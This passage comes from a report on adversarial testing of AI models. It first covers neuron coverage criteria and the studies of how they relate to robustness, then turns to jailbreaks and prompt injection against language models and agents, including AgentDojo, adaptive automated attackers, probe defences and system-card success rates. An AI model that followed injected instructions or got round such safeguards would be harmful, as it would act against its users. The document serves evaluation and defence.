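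| Neuron | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |

With a threshold of 0, A activates neurons 1 and 4, and B adds neuron 2, so neuron coverage is 75%. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas for several variants. Applied to the same two inputs, they produce very different percentages:

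| Criterion | What it counts | Coverage by A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | neurons above the threshold | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | quarters of each neuron's training range that some test reaches | 7 of 16 = 44% |
| Boundary coverage | regions above and below each neuron's training range | 1 of 8 = 12.5% |
| Strong activation coverage | only the regions above the training range | 1 of 4 = 25% |
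| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | neurons that are the most active in their layer for some test | 2 of 4 = 50% |

K-multisection coverage also depends heavily on the size of the suite. Each test can reach at most one section per neuron, so with 1,500 sections per neuron, a common choice, 100 tests can cover at most 6.7% of them.

### Other adequacy criteria

Some criteria count things other than neurons. Surprise coverage, for example, divides the range of surprise scores into equal intervals and counts how many the suite fills. Testers also use these scores for detection.

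Input distribution coverage uses an autoencoder to reduce each input to a few features, then counts the combinations of feature values that appear in the suite. With three features divided into three intervals each, there are 27 pairs of intervals from different features. One input covers three of those pairs, and nine well-chosen inputs can cover all 27. The score depends only on the inputs and the autoencoder, so a suite gets the same score whether or not the model under test is robust.

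Decision-boundary coverage measures how thoroughly the tests explore the borders between the model's classes. The toolkit by Kao and colleagues finds points on a border by bisection, repeatedly halving the distance between two points on opposite sides. Boundary coverage is closer to adversarial testing, since a small change to a seed can alter its label only if the seed is near a border. But a suite can include many border points and still miss the one nearest to a particular seed.

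Mutation score comes from deliberately damaging the model. The tester makes many mutants, either by altering the trained network, as Wang and colleagues did for their detector, or by introducing a fault before training. A suite "kills" a mutant if its results differ from those of the original model:

mutation score = mutants killed / all mutants

A suite that kills 14 of 20 mutants has a mutation score of 70%. Adversarial inputs are probably good at killing mutants, since they changed label on far more of Wang and colleagues' mutants than correctly classified natural images did, but so did misclassified natural images. A high mutation score therefore shows that the suite would detect a damaged model, but the suite may not contain any adversarial inputs.

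### DeepXplore's search

DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues' tool, looks for inputs on which similar models disagree and which activate new neurons. It starts from a seed that all the models assign to the same class c, picks one model j at random, and changes the input to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where the sum covers every model except j, Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first two terms push model j away from the shared answer while the others keep it. The last term raises coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

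The tool follows the gradient, as an attack does, until the models' predictions differ. After each step, it applies rules meant to keep the input realistic. For images, it may change the brightness of the whole image, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that look like dirt on a lens.

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test 15 models, with 132,057 neurons in total, on five datasets of images, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. It found thousands of errors, taking about a second per error on a laptop. Its inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than the same number of adversarial inputs. Retraining models on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

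These results made coverage look promising, but they don't show how much it contributed. The search would look for disagreements even if λ₂ were zero, and a tool designed to raise coverage should reach higher coverage than methods that ignore it. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone might not reveal many errors. *RobOT* notes that the evaluations of DeepXplore and several later tools measured accuracy after retraining, not robustness.

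### Why a few inputs can cover most neurons

A single activation covers a neuron permanently, so coverage rises quickly at first. If each neuron responds to a random tenth of inputs, the expected coverage after n inputs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after 10 inputs, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. Real neurons respond at different rates, and some hardly ever respond, so coverage usually levels off well below 100%. Lowering the activation threshold can also raise coverage without adding a test.

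Neuron coverage also ignores which neurons activate together. Pei and colleagues describe a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and might mistake a clown for a car. Regular testing would miss this error because very few pictures contain a red nose, which activates both the "nose" neuron and the "red" neuron. A test suite can still cover both neurons without including a clown, because an ordinary face activates the first and a red car activates the second.

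Adversarial inputs can fail to increase coverage for a similar reason. Suppose the two-feature model from the first section, with the score 3x₁ − x₂, has two hidden neurons that each pass on one feature. The seed (1, 2) activates both neurons, so a single test reaches 100% coverage. The adversarial input (0.7, 2.3) makes the model fail, but it activates the same two neurons and so leaves coverage unchanged.

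### The correlation studies

Dong and colleagues ran the largest early test of whether coverage and robustness are correlated. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on handwritten digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each method, producing 75 more models. They then computed 25 measures of coverage, robustness and other properties for all 100 models.

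They compared the measures with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For every pair of models, it checks whether two measures rank the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The τ between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, which estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial input, was between −0.16 and −0.29. If there were no ties, the model with higher coverage was also more robust in about 36–42% of pairs.

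Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the other robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Among the other coverage criteria, only strong activation coverage correlated positively with CLEVER, and this correlation was weak and appeared only for CIFAR-10. Several criteria had negative correlations.

Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same test images for every model trained on a dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the models, not the test suites. A large network may have lower coverage than a small one because it has more neurons. The result is good evidence against ranking models by coverage, but it provides little evidence about whether a suite with higher coverage finds more failures in a given model, which is what a tester wants to know.

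Their second analysis, which comes closer to answering the question, compared how much the adversarial inputs raised coverage with how much retraining on those inputs raised robustness. The two were unrelated for almost every criterion, and the correlation was negative for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, robustness improved more when the retrained model preserved more of the original's behaviour on ordinary images. Some other correlations differed between network designs, and the GoogLeNet models often showed the opposite pattern to the rest.

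Yang and colleagues describe a more direct experiment from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), in which Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term rewarding higher neuron coverage to the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack became worse at finding adversarial inputs. Li and colleagues had warned in 2019 that coverage criteria based on a network's structure could be misleading. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that may explain why: adversarial inputs are spread throughout the regions into which these criteria divide a network's behaviour, so covering an empty region does not particularly help to find them.

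### Retraining on failed tests

Fixing the bug behind a failed test usually improves a program. Developers of a neural network generally add the failed tests to the training data and retrain the model, which can change its behavior on any input. Whether a test was useful therefore depends partly on what the model learns from it.

Yang and colleagues replicated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using four image datasets. They used DeepHunter, a tool that randomly rotates, blurs, brightens or otherwise alters images and keeps those that raise coverage. When they retrained models on suites with increasingly high coverage, none of their measures of model quality improved steadily.

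They then separated the failures DeepHunter found into images that raised coverage and images that didn't, and retrained models on each group. Both groups contained only images that the current model misclassified, so the comparison tested whether error-exposing images are more useful for retraining when they also raise coverage. The resulting models didn't differ significantly on any of 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A small difference could have gone undetected, but they found no clear benefit from raising coverage.

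Gradient attacks caused significantly more misclassifications than DeepHunter did. However, adversarial training with those attacks didn't repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's tests fell (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't repair the failures gradient attacks had found either.

Yan and colleagues attributed the mismatch to changes such as rotation, which gradient attacks don't use. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by running two versions of DeepHunter, one that only added noise or altered pixel values, contrast and brightness, and one that only moved, distorted or blurred the image. Adversarial training helped no more against the first version than against the second, so the type of change doesn't fully explain the result.

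Coverage-guided tools can find real failures that an adversarial test misses, as ordinary robustness tests can. They may find these failures because they change images in varied ways, not because they use a coverage score. To check, a tester would have to compare such a tool with one that makes the same changes but chooses which images to keep at random.

### Does coverage measure variety instead?

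One objection to these studies is that their standard for coverage is too high. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A suite of only adversarial inputs may expose many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. In ordinary software, too, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none.

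This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of variety, but accepting it means giving up the claim that higher coverage implies a more robust model. Variety is also hard to define. Two images can differ in their pixels, in what they show, or in the responses they cause inside the network, and they can differ greatly in one of these ways but little in another. For example, an adversarial input looks almost identical to its seed but can produce a very different internal response.

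Another reply is that the early criteria were too crude. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes Neural Coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC = (1/m²) · Σ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where the sum runs over every pair of neurons, including each neuron paired with itself, and cov is the covariance of their outputs across the suite. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold, and tests generated with its guidance exposed more varied errors.

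Kim, Humbatova and colleagues found several problems with using the variance of neuron outputs as a coverage measure, including that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original tests.

NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It rises from 25 to 62.5 if the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if they come last. In Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

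NLC also has no maximum, so it can't tell testers when to stop, and one layer with large outputs can dominate the total. It can even give the same score to layers whose neurons vary together in different ways. These two covariance matrices both have entries that add up to 16:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 0 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They accept that this would not solve the other problems.

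The two teams also disagree about which inputs a good criterion should score highly. NLC's designers took 1,000 test images and added adversarial changes that failed to alter the model's answers. They expected these images to score lower than the full set of 10,000 ordinary images. Only NLC ranked them that way, while the other criteria scored the altered images higher. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that the altered images are valuable because they lie closer to the model's decision boundaries. Whichever team is right, the result shows that a rise in coverage during an attack doesn't mean the attack is succeeding.

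### RobOT: guiding tests by the loss

*RobOT* replaces coverage with a measure based on the model's loss, which attacks already try to raise. Its main measure, first-order loss or FOL, estimates how much more an attack could still raise the loss within the perturbation budget. For a test x′ made from a seed x under the infinity norm, with g for the gradient of the loss at x′,

FOL = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

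The first term is the largest increase the budget allows if the gradient stays the same, and the second is the part the attack has already achieved. A value near zero suggests that the attack has reached a local worst case.

If the loss for the two-feature model is the negative of the score, g is (−3, 1). With ε = 0.3, the first term is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. At the seed (1, 2), the input has not changed yet, so FOL is 1.2. FOL is 0.6 halfway to the worst input, at (0.85, 2.15), and zero at the worst input, (0.7, 2.3).

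The version for the 2 norm is less convincing. *RobOT* gives it as ε · ‖g‖₂, without the second term, so for this model it equals about 0.95 everywhere, including at the worst input. Both versions, like gradient attacks, are also unreliable when a defence masks the gradient, because FOL is then zero at the seed itself, as if the attack had already finished.

*RobOT* selects tests with both high and low FOL, so that the model trains on weak and strong attacks. The paper compares this approach with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, by giving each the same time to generate tests and then retraining the model on them. The averages over four image datasets were:

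| Time | Tests, RobOT | Tests, ADAPT | Robustness gain, RobOT | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1% | 34.2% |

RobOT produced fewer tests but larger gains. After 20 minutes, its gain was 69.0% versus 27.2% on pictures of clothes, but 27.4% versus 20.5% on CIFAR-10. RobOT's selection rules also did better in almost every case than DeepGini, which picks the tests the model is least certain about.

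These gains are in robustness to two fairly simple attacks, the single gradient step and PGD with ten steps. To measure the gains, the paper describes one set of adversarial inputs per dataset, and a retrained model can resist old inputs while remaining vulnerable to new ones. The results are good evidence that the loss is a better guide than coverage for improving robustness, but they don't show how well the retrained models would resist AutoAttack or an adaptive attack.

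The paper's results also support keeping some variety in the tests. Models retrained on gradient attacks were on average 19–26% less robust to tests from DeepXplore, ADAPT and a third coverage-guided tool, DLFuzz, than to the attacks. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of tests expose different failures.

### Coverage tools in 2026

Researchers haven't settled on one criterion for test adequacy. In *ADEPT*, Kao and colleagues put neuron coverage and its variants, surprise adequacy, input distribution coverage, decision-boundary coverage and both kinds of mutation score into one program. Before that, each criterion typically needed its own software and preparation, and some had no public code. ADEPT runs them all with the same kind of command and records the settings and computing time with each score. This makes fair comparisons easier, but Kao and colleagues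 don't test which criterion best predicts anything testers care about.

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compare criteria as guides for fuzzing, which repeatedly alters seeds and, in this case, keeps the altered inputs that raise coverage. They combined seven criteria with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, for 84 configurations. The choice of criterion had a large effect on the running time:

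| Criterion guiding the search | Average time per dataset |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the class | 2.1 hours |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 2.5 hours |
| Neuron coverage | 18.6 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 52.5 hours |

The choice of criterion to guide the search had little effect on the results. On CIFAR-100, a search guided by distance from the class centre reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, compared with 75.8% for a search guided by k-multisection coverage itself. Retraining raised accuracy on new failures from 2.8% to 80.4% on average, with only small differences between criteria. The starting accuracy was bound to be low because the tool collects images that the model gets wrong.

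The choice of seeds mattered more. TensorFuzz, an older method, found failures from only 7% of the seeds because it kept returning to recently altered images. Vekariya and colleagues limited how often the tool could alter each seed, which raised the share to 78%. On CIFAR-100, retraining on these failures improved accuracy on new failures by 60 points more than retraining on TensorFuzz's failures did. It also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images, while retraining on TensorFuzz's failures reduced it by 43 points.

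Their figures also show that coverage criteria can rank the same test sets in opposite orders. For traffic signs, neuron coverage was 52% for the ordinary test images and 82–86% for the seven sets of failures. Distance-based surprise coverage was 85% for the ordinary images and 45–61% for the failures. A tester who relied on surprise coverage would have preferred the ordinary images, even though the model passed almost all of those tests.

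*FuzzInsight* studies changes such as fog, rain and blur, and explicitly excludes adversarial robustness within a p-norm budget. All 84 configurations used some form of coverage guidance, so the results don't establish whether guidance is better than none. Its advice to choose a criterion that takes little compute and use many different seeds is sensible for ordinary robustness tests, but the study provides no evidence that either step finds more adversarial inputs.

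### Coverage in an adversarial test report

Coverage is most useful for checking the seeds. If the seeds for a driving model activate far fewer neurons than a larger collection of road scenes, the tester can look at which scenes activate the remaining neurons. The tester may find that the seeds include no night driving. Adding night scenes lets the attacks start from conditions the test would otherwise have missed. Coverage can also help a tester choose which unlabelled inputs to label first, or compare two suites of the same size on the same model.

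Developers should not include a coverage figure in the pass threshold or use it in place of an attack. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is 40% on a suite that covers 95% of its neurons and 35% on a suite that covers 60%, with the same seeds and budget. The second suite has found more failures, and its lower coverage is no reason to discount them. Developers also should not present one model as more robust than another because the same suite covers more of its neurons.

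If the report includes coverage, it should name the criterion and give the threshold or number of sections, the layers measured, and the number of tests. It should also give separate figures for the seeds and the attacked inputs, since even unsuccessful attacks can raise coverage. Inputs that nobody can label can also raise coverage, so the tester should remove them before calculating it.

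## What changes for language models and agents?

The tests in the earlier sections start from a labelled seed, limit how far an attacker can change it, and compare the model's answer with the label. Language models generate text in response to text, so there is usually no single right answer to compare with and no natural limit on the change. The same problems arise with agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks.

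A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party who may never see the agent's output. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its model's safety tests, also uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, so it matters which kind of attack a published figure covers.

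| Part of the test | Image classifier | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | a labelled image the model gets right | a harmful request the model refuses | a user's task the agent does correctly |
| What the attacker controls | pixels, within a budget | the user's side of the conversation | some of the material the agent reads |
| Unwanted output | any wrong label | harmful help | an action the user didn't ask for |
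| Test oracle | the seed's label | a person or model that grades the reply | a check on what the agent did |

In image tests, keeping the changes to an image small keeps its original label correct. A jailbreak test doesn't need this limit, because a harmful reply is unwanted however long or strange the prompt is. Testers can instead limit the number of attempts, the attacker's access to the model or, for prompt injection, the places where the attacker can write. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced a test environment for agents, suggests limiting the length or format of the injected text to match realistic attackers more closely.

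Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one run and a harmful reply on the next. Testers therefore have to estimate each attack prompt's success rate from repeated runs. An attack that fails in all 200 runs could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

### Graders and their errors

Researchers testing a language model must judge whether its reply to a harmful request would help a person do harm. Early studies only searched the reply for certain phrases. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have largely replaced this method with grading by another language model. People can grade replies too, but non-experts often can't tell whether technical instructions would work.

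Model graders fall short of human judgement. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful, and some attacks can fool the grader as well as the model. A defence can also look better than it is if it filters replies with a program similar to the grader, because the filter removes the replies the grader would have flagged and both miss the remaining harmful ones.

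Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low success rate. If p is the true rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the grader detects 90% of those but also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.45% + 1.99% = 2.44%, almost five times the true rate, and fewer than one in five recorded successes is real.

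The tester can estimate s and f by having people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies, and then solve the formula for p. But the answer is sensitive to small mistakes in these estimates. If the tester estimates f as 1% when it is really 2%, the corrected rate is 1.6% instead of 0.5%. A defence may also change the kind of reply the model gives, so error rates measured on one system may not hold for another.

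Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the developer's policy. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes such a case. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce known software exploits and reported 11 candidate successes. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy permitted one. Six of the other ten sessions produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model. Fable 5.1 never supplied a complete exploit alone, but a grader who asked whether it had contributed to one could reasonably count those four as successes.

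### Checking what an agent did

Agents offer a better oracle because their actions leave traces. AgentDojo places an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat, where the agent's tools can read and change the records. Each security test pairs a user's task with a task the attacker wants done. The attacker's text appears where untrusted material would naturally be, such as the body of an email. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

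After the run, a short program inspects the records. If the attacker wanted a payment, for example, the program checks whether the money was sent. No one has to interpret the agent's wording, and the same final records always get the same result.

AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's tasks as if the user had asked for them, which identifies tasks the agent can't do at all. If an agent completes only 40% of the attacker's tasks when its user asks, an attack success rate of 20% means that the attack succeeded on half as many tasks as the agent can do. A more skilled agent with the same caution might have a higher attack success rate.

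The test must also cover the user's task, because an agent that stops whenever it opens an email is safe but doesn't help the user. *StepGuard* (2026), which studies models that screen an agent's actions before they take effect, therefore measures both attack success and task completion. It uses AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful third-party instructions. An agent could do well on many security tests by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, but it would then fail some tasks in AgentDyn.

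Checks on the records catch only what their designers thought to look for. If an injected instruction made the agent give its user a misleading summary, the records might look normal. Rando and colleagues add that such environments are simulated and that new tasks are expensive to build.

### Are these problems harder than the image case?

In a 2026 conference paper, Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. They worry that another decade of research may produce little progress, since researchers haven't solved even the simpler problem of defending image classifiers.

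They point out that "harmful" output has no formal definition, unlike a wrong label. The p-norm budget for changes to an image never described all real attacks, but a robust model had to at least resist small changes, and everyone could measure that the same way. Language models have no equivalent test. It isn't obvious what should count as an attack, since a prompt that already contains the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it exposes no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

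The problems are harder to solve for language models because text consists of separate words or word fragments. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. There is also no exact loss function for "harmful", so attack programs optimize a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that people still found stronger attacks than programs did. Defenders therefore lack a reliable way to search for the worst case, and most train against attacks they already know.

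Unreliable graders and unannounced model changes make evaluation harder. Many leading models are available only through their developers' services, so a tester who gets a different result a month later may not know whether the cause was a change to the model, a change to a filter around it, or chance.

Rando and colleagues also consider the reply that researchers are finally working on real security problems instead of artificial ones, so the added difficulty is a sign of maturity. They partly accept this, and think showing a real weakness is valuable even without an exact definition of harm. For scientific progress, though, they recommend studying narrow, formally defined problems, such as jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix.

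Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier must still label a picture of a cat correctly, whereas a language model should never give out instructions for explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take so many forms that this prohibition is hard to define or test.

Some researchers think layers of filters around a model may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these filters protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst attacks.

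Their argument is strongest for jailbreaks. They acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal and that a test can measure success directly. An environment like AgentDojo therefore makes success much easier to define, but it does not make attacks easier to find.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attack prompts is easy to run and gives every model the same test, but it becomes less useful over time. Developers can train their models on similar prompts, and scores eventually approach the maximum. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests for this reason.

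The way testers choose prompts can also favour one model. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5% of all attack prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers use only prompts that A fails on, A resists none of them and B resists 95%, even though the two models are equally robust overall.

OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test has this bias because attacker models wrote its prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those GPT models to do worse. Half of the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, which helps show whether GPT-6 Astra can resist more than familiar attacks.

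An adaptive attacker responds to what the model does. In one of Anthropic's jailbreak tests, the attacker is a language model without the usual training to refuse. It can call the model under test up to 400 times. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked it, and it can go back to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check determines whether it reached its goal.

OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test also lets attackers adjust over several turns. If attackers get n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Robust accuracy applies the same worst-case rule to each seed.

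Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to the defence, in both language models and image classifiers. Testers should therefore use fixed test sets mainly for quick checks on new versions.

### What repetition does to a success rate

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

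1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some situations are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of attempts in half of the test scenarios and never succeed in the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario is only 43%.

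An attacker can raise the success rate by learning from earlier attempts. If the rate is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 2% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success rises to 78%. Copies of one message sent to many agents that run the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated attempts also give the operator more opportunities to notice the attacker and step in.

According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, a single prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, the rate without safeguards would have reached 79% after about eight attempts and near certainty long before 200, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant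 than average.

A report should give both the attack success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, because readers can't calculate the second from the first. It should also give the number of attempts allowed.

### Prompt injection in the system cards of late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published results in September 2026 on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. It consists of prompt injections that competitors submitted, selected because they worked on many models. Its scenarios cover coding, other tools and graphical interfaces, and the attackers' aims include stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The figures estimate the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts:

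| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | general filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | the same |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | the same |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | whatever the public service includes |

The figure for Google's Gemini comes from Anthropic's card. Anthropic puts most of the other companies' models between 24% and 53%. OpenAI gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

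Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% for one attempt and 0.7% for ten, based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. In 23% of the runs, one of the general filters had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so these rates measure the two models and their filters together.

Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic reports the results with and without its probes, programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. With the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on, the results were:

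| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes cut the attack success rate per attempt by 78% but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%. The probes would therefore give a chosen target less protection against an attacker with 200 tries than the 78% figure suggests.

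The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often per attempt as against Opus 5. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers had a 0.3% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, while Shade succeeded in most of its own coding scenarios. The scenarios differ and Shade had many more attempts, so better attacks don't explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only the benchmark would have badly underestimated what a persistent attacker can do.

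These results partly support both sides of the argument about progress. Newer models resist known attacks much better than their predecessors, as the optimists say. But against Shade, Fable 5.1 was barely better than Fable 5, which fits Rando and colleagues' distinction between typical and worst cases. The true worst case may be worse than the Shade results, because Gray Swan didn't retrain Shade against the newest models.

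OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections per query, up from 96.23% before. It resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override instructions. Because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, these rates may not carry over to an unfamiliar attacker, so the Gray Swan result is a useful outside check.

Safeguards can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed against agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

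### What can be compared across laboratories

The Gray Swan benchmark comes closest to a common test. Anthropic and OpenAI both report the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI used 1,810, all drawn from competitions in the first half of 2026. The difference between 1.0% and 8.5% is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in resistance to these attacks. The gap between Astra's 8.5% and Gemini's 9.2% is too small to rank them, given the different safeguards and slightly different attack sets.

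Models that the competitors attacked directly tend to do worse on the benchmark, because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic leaves such models out of its comparison. Anyone who adds figures from another source should check whether the competitors targeted those models.

The companies' internal results can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 9.26% are both success rates for automated attackers, but the attackers, tasks and number of attempts differ, so the two figures don't show that Astra is 44 times more resistant. The published scores can also cause confusion because OpenAI reports the share of attacks that fail, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed.

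Comparisons between models from one company are safer if they come from the same card. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Settings can also change by accident. Gray Swan found that Claude had used step-by-step reasoning in some earlier runs labelled as having it switched off, because a default setting had changed.

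All of these results are for models that the companies have since updated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both date from November, and testers would need to run the attacks again to assess the new models.

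## What do standards and laws ask for, and what do testers do?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves which attacks to report in their system cards. Standards bodies have published more general, voluntary guidance on testing AI. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy for models.

### International standards

ISO and IEC, which develop international standards together, have published several documents on testing AI. Companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. A technical report only provides information, while a technical specification can contain requirements for only those who choose to follow it.

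ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, defines adversarial testing as trying to create and run adversarial examples to find defects in a model. By this definition, someone who looks for adversarial inputs and finds none has still run an adversarial test. The definition sets no minimum effort, so both a single gradient step on ten images and a month of adaptive attacks would count.

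The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021), a technical report, surveys ways to assess it. Part 2 (2023) deals with formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a region, as Katz and colleagues' program does for small networks.

A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), is a technical specification that explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose tests to match. The makers of a face-recognition lock would presumably list deliberate attacks among the risks, while the makers of a program that forecasts a bakery's sales probably wouldn't. Two companies could therefore both follow the specification and do very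 different amounts of adversarial testing.

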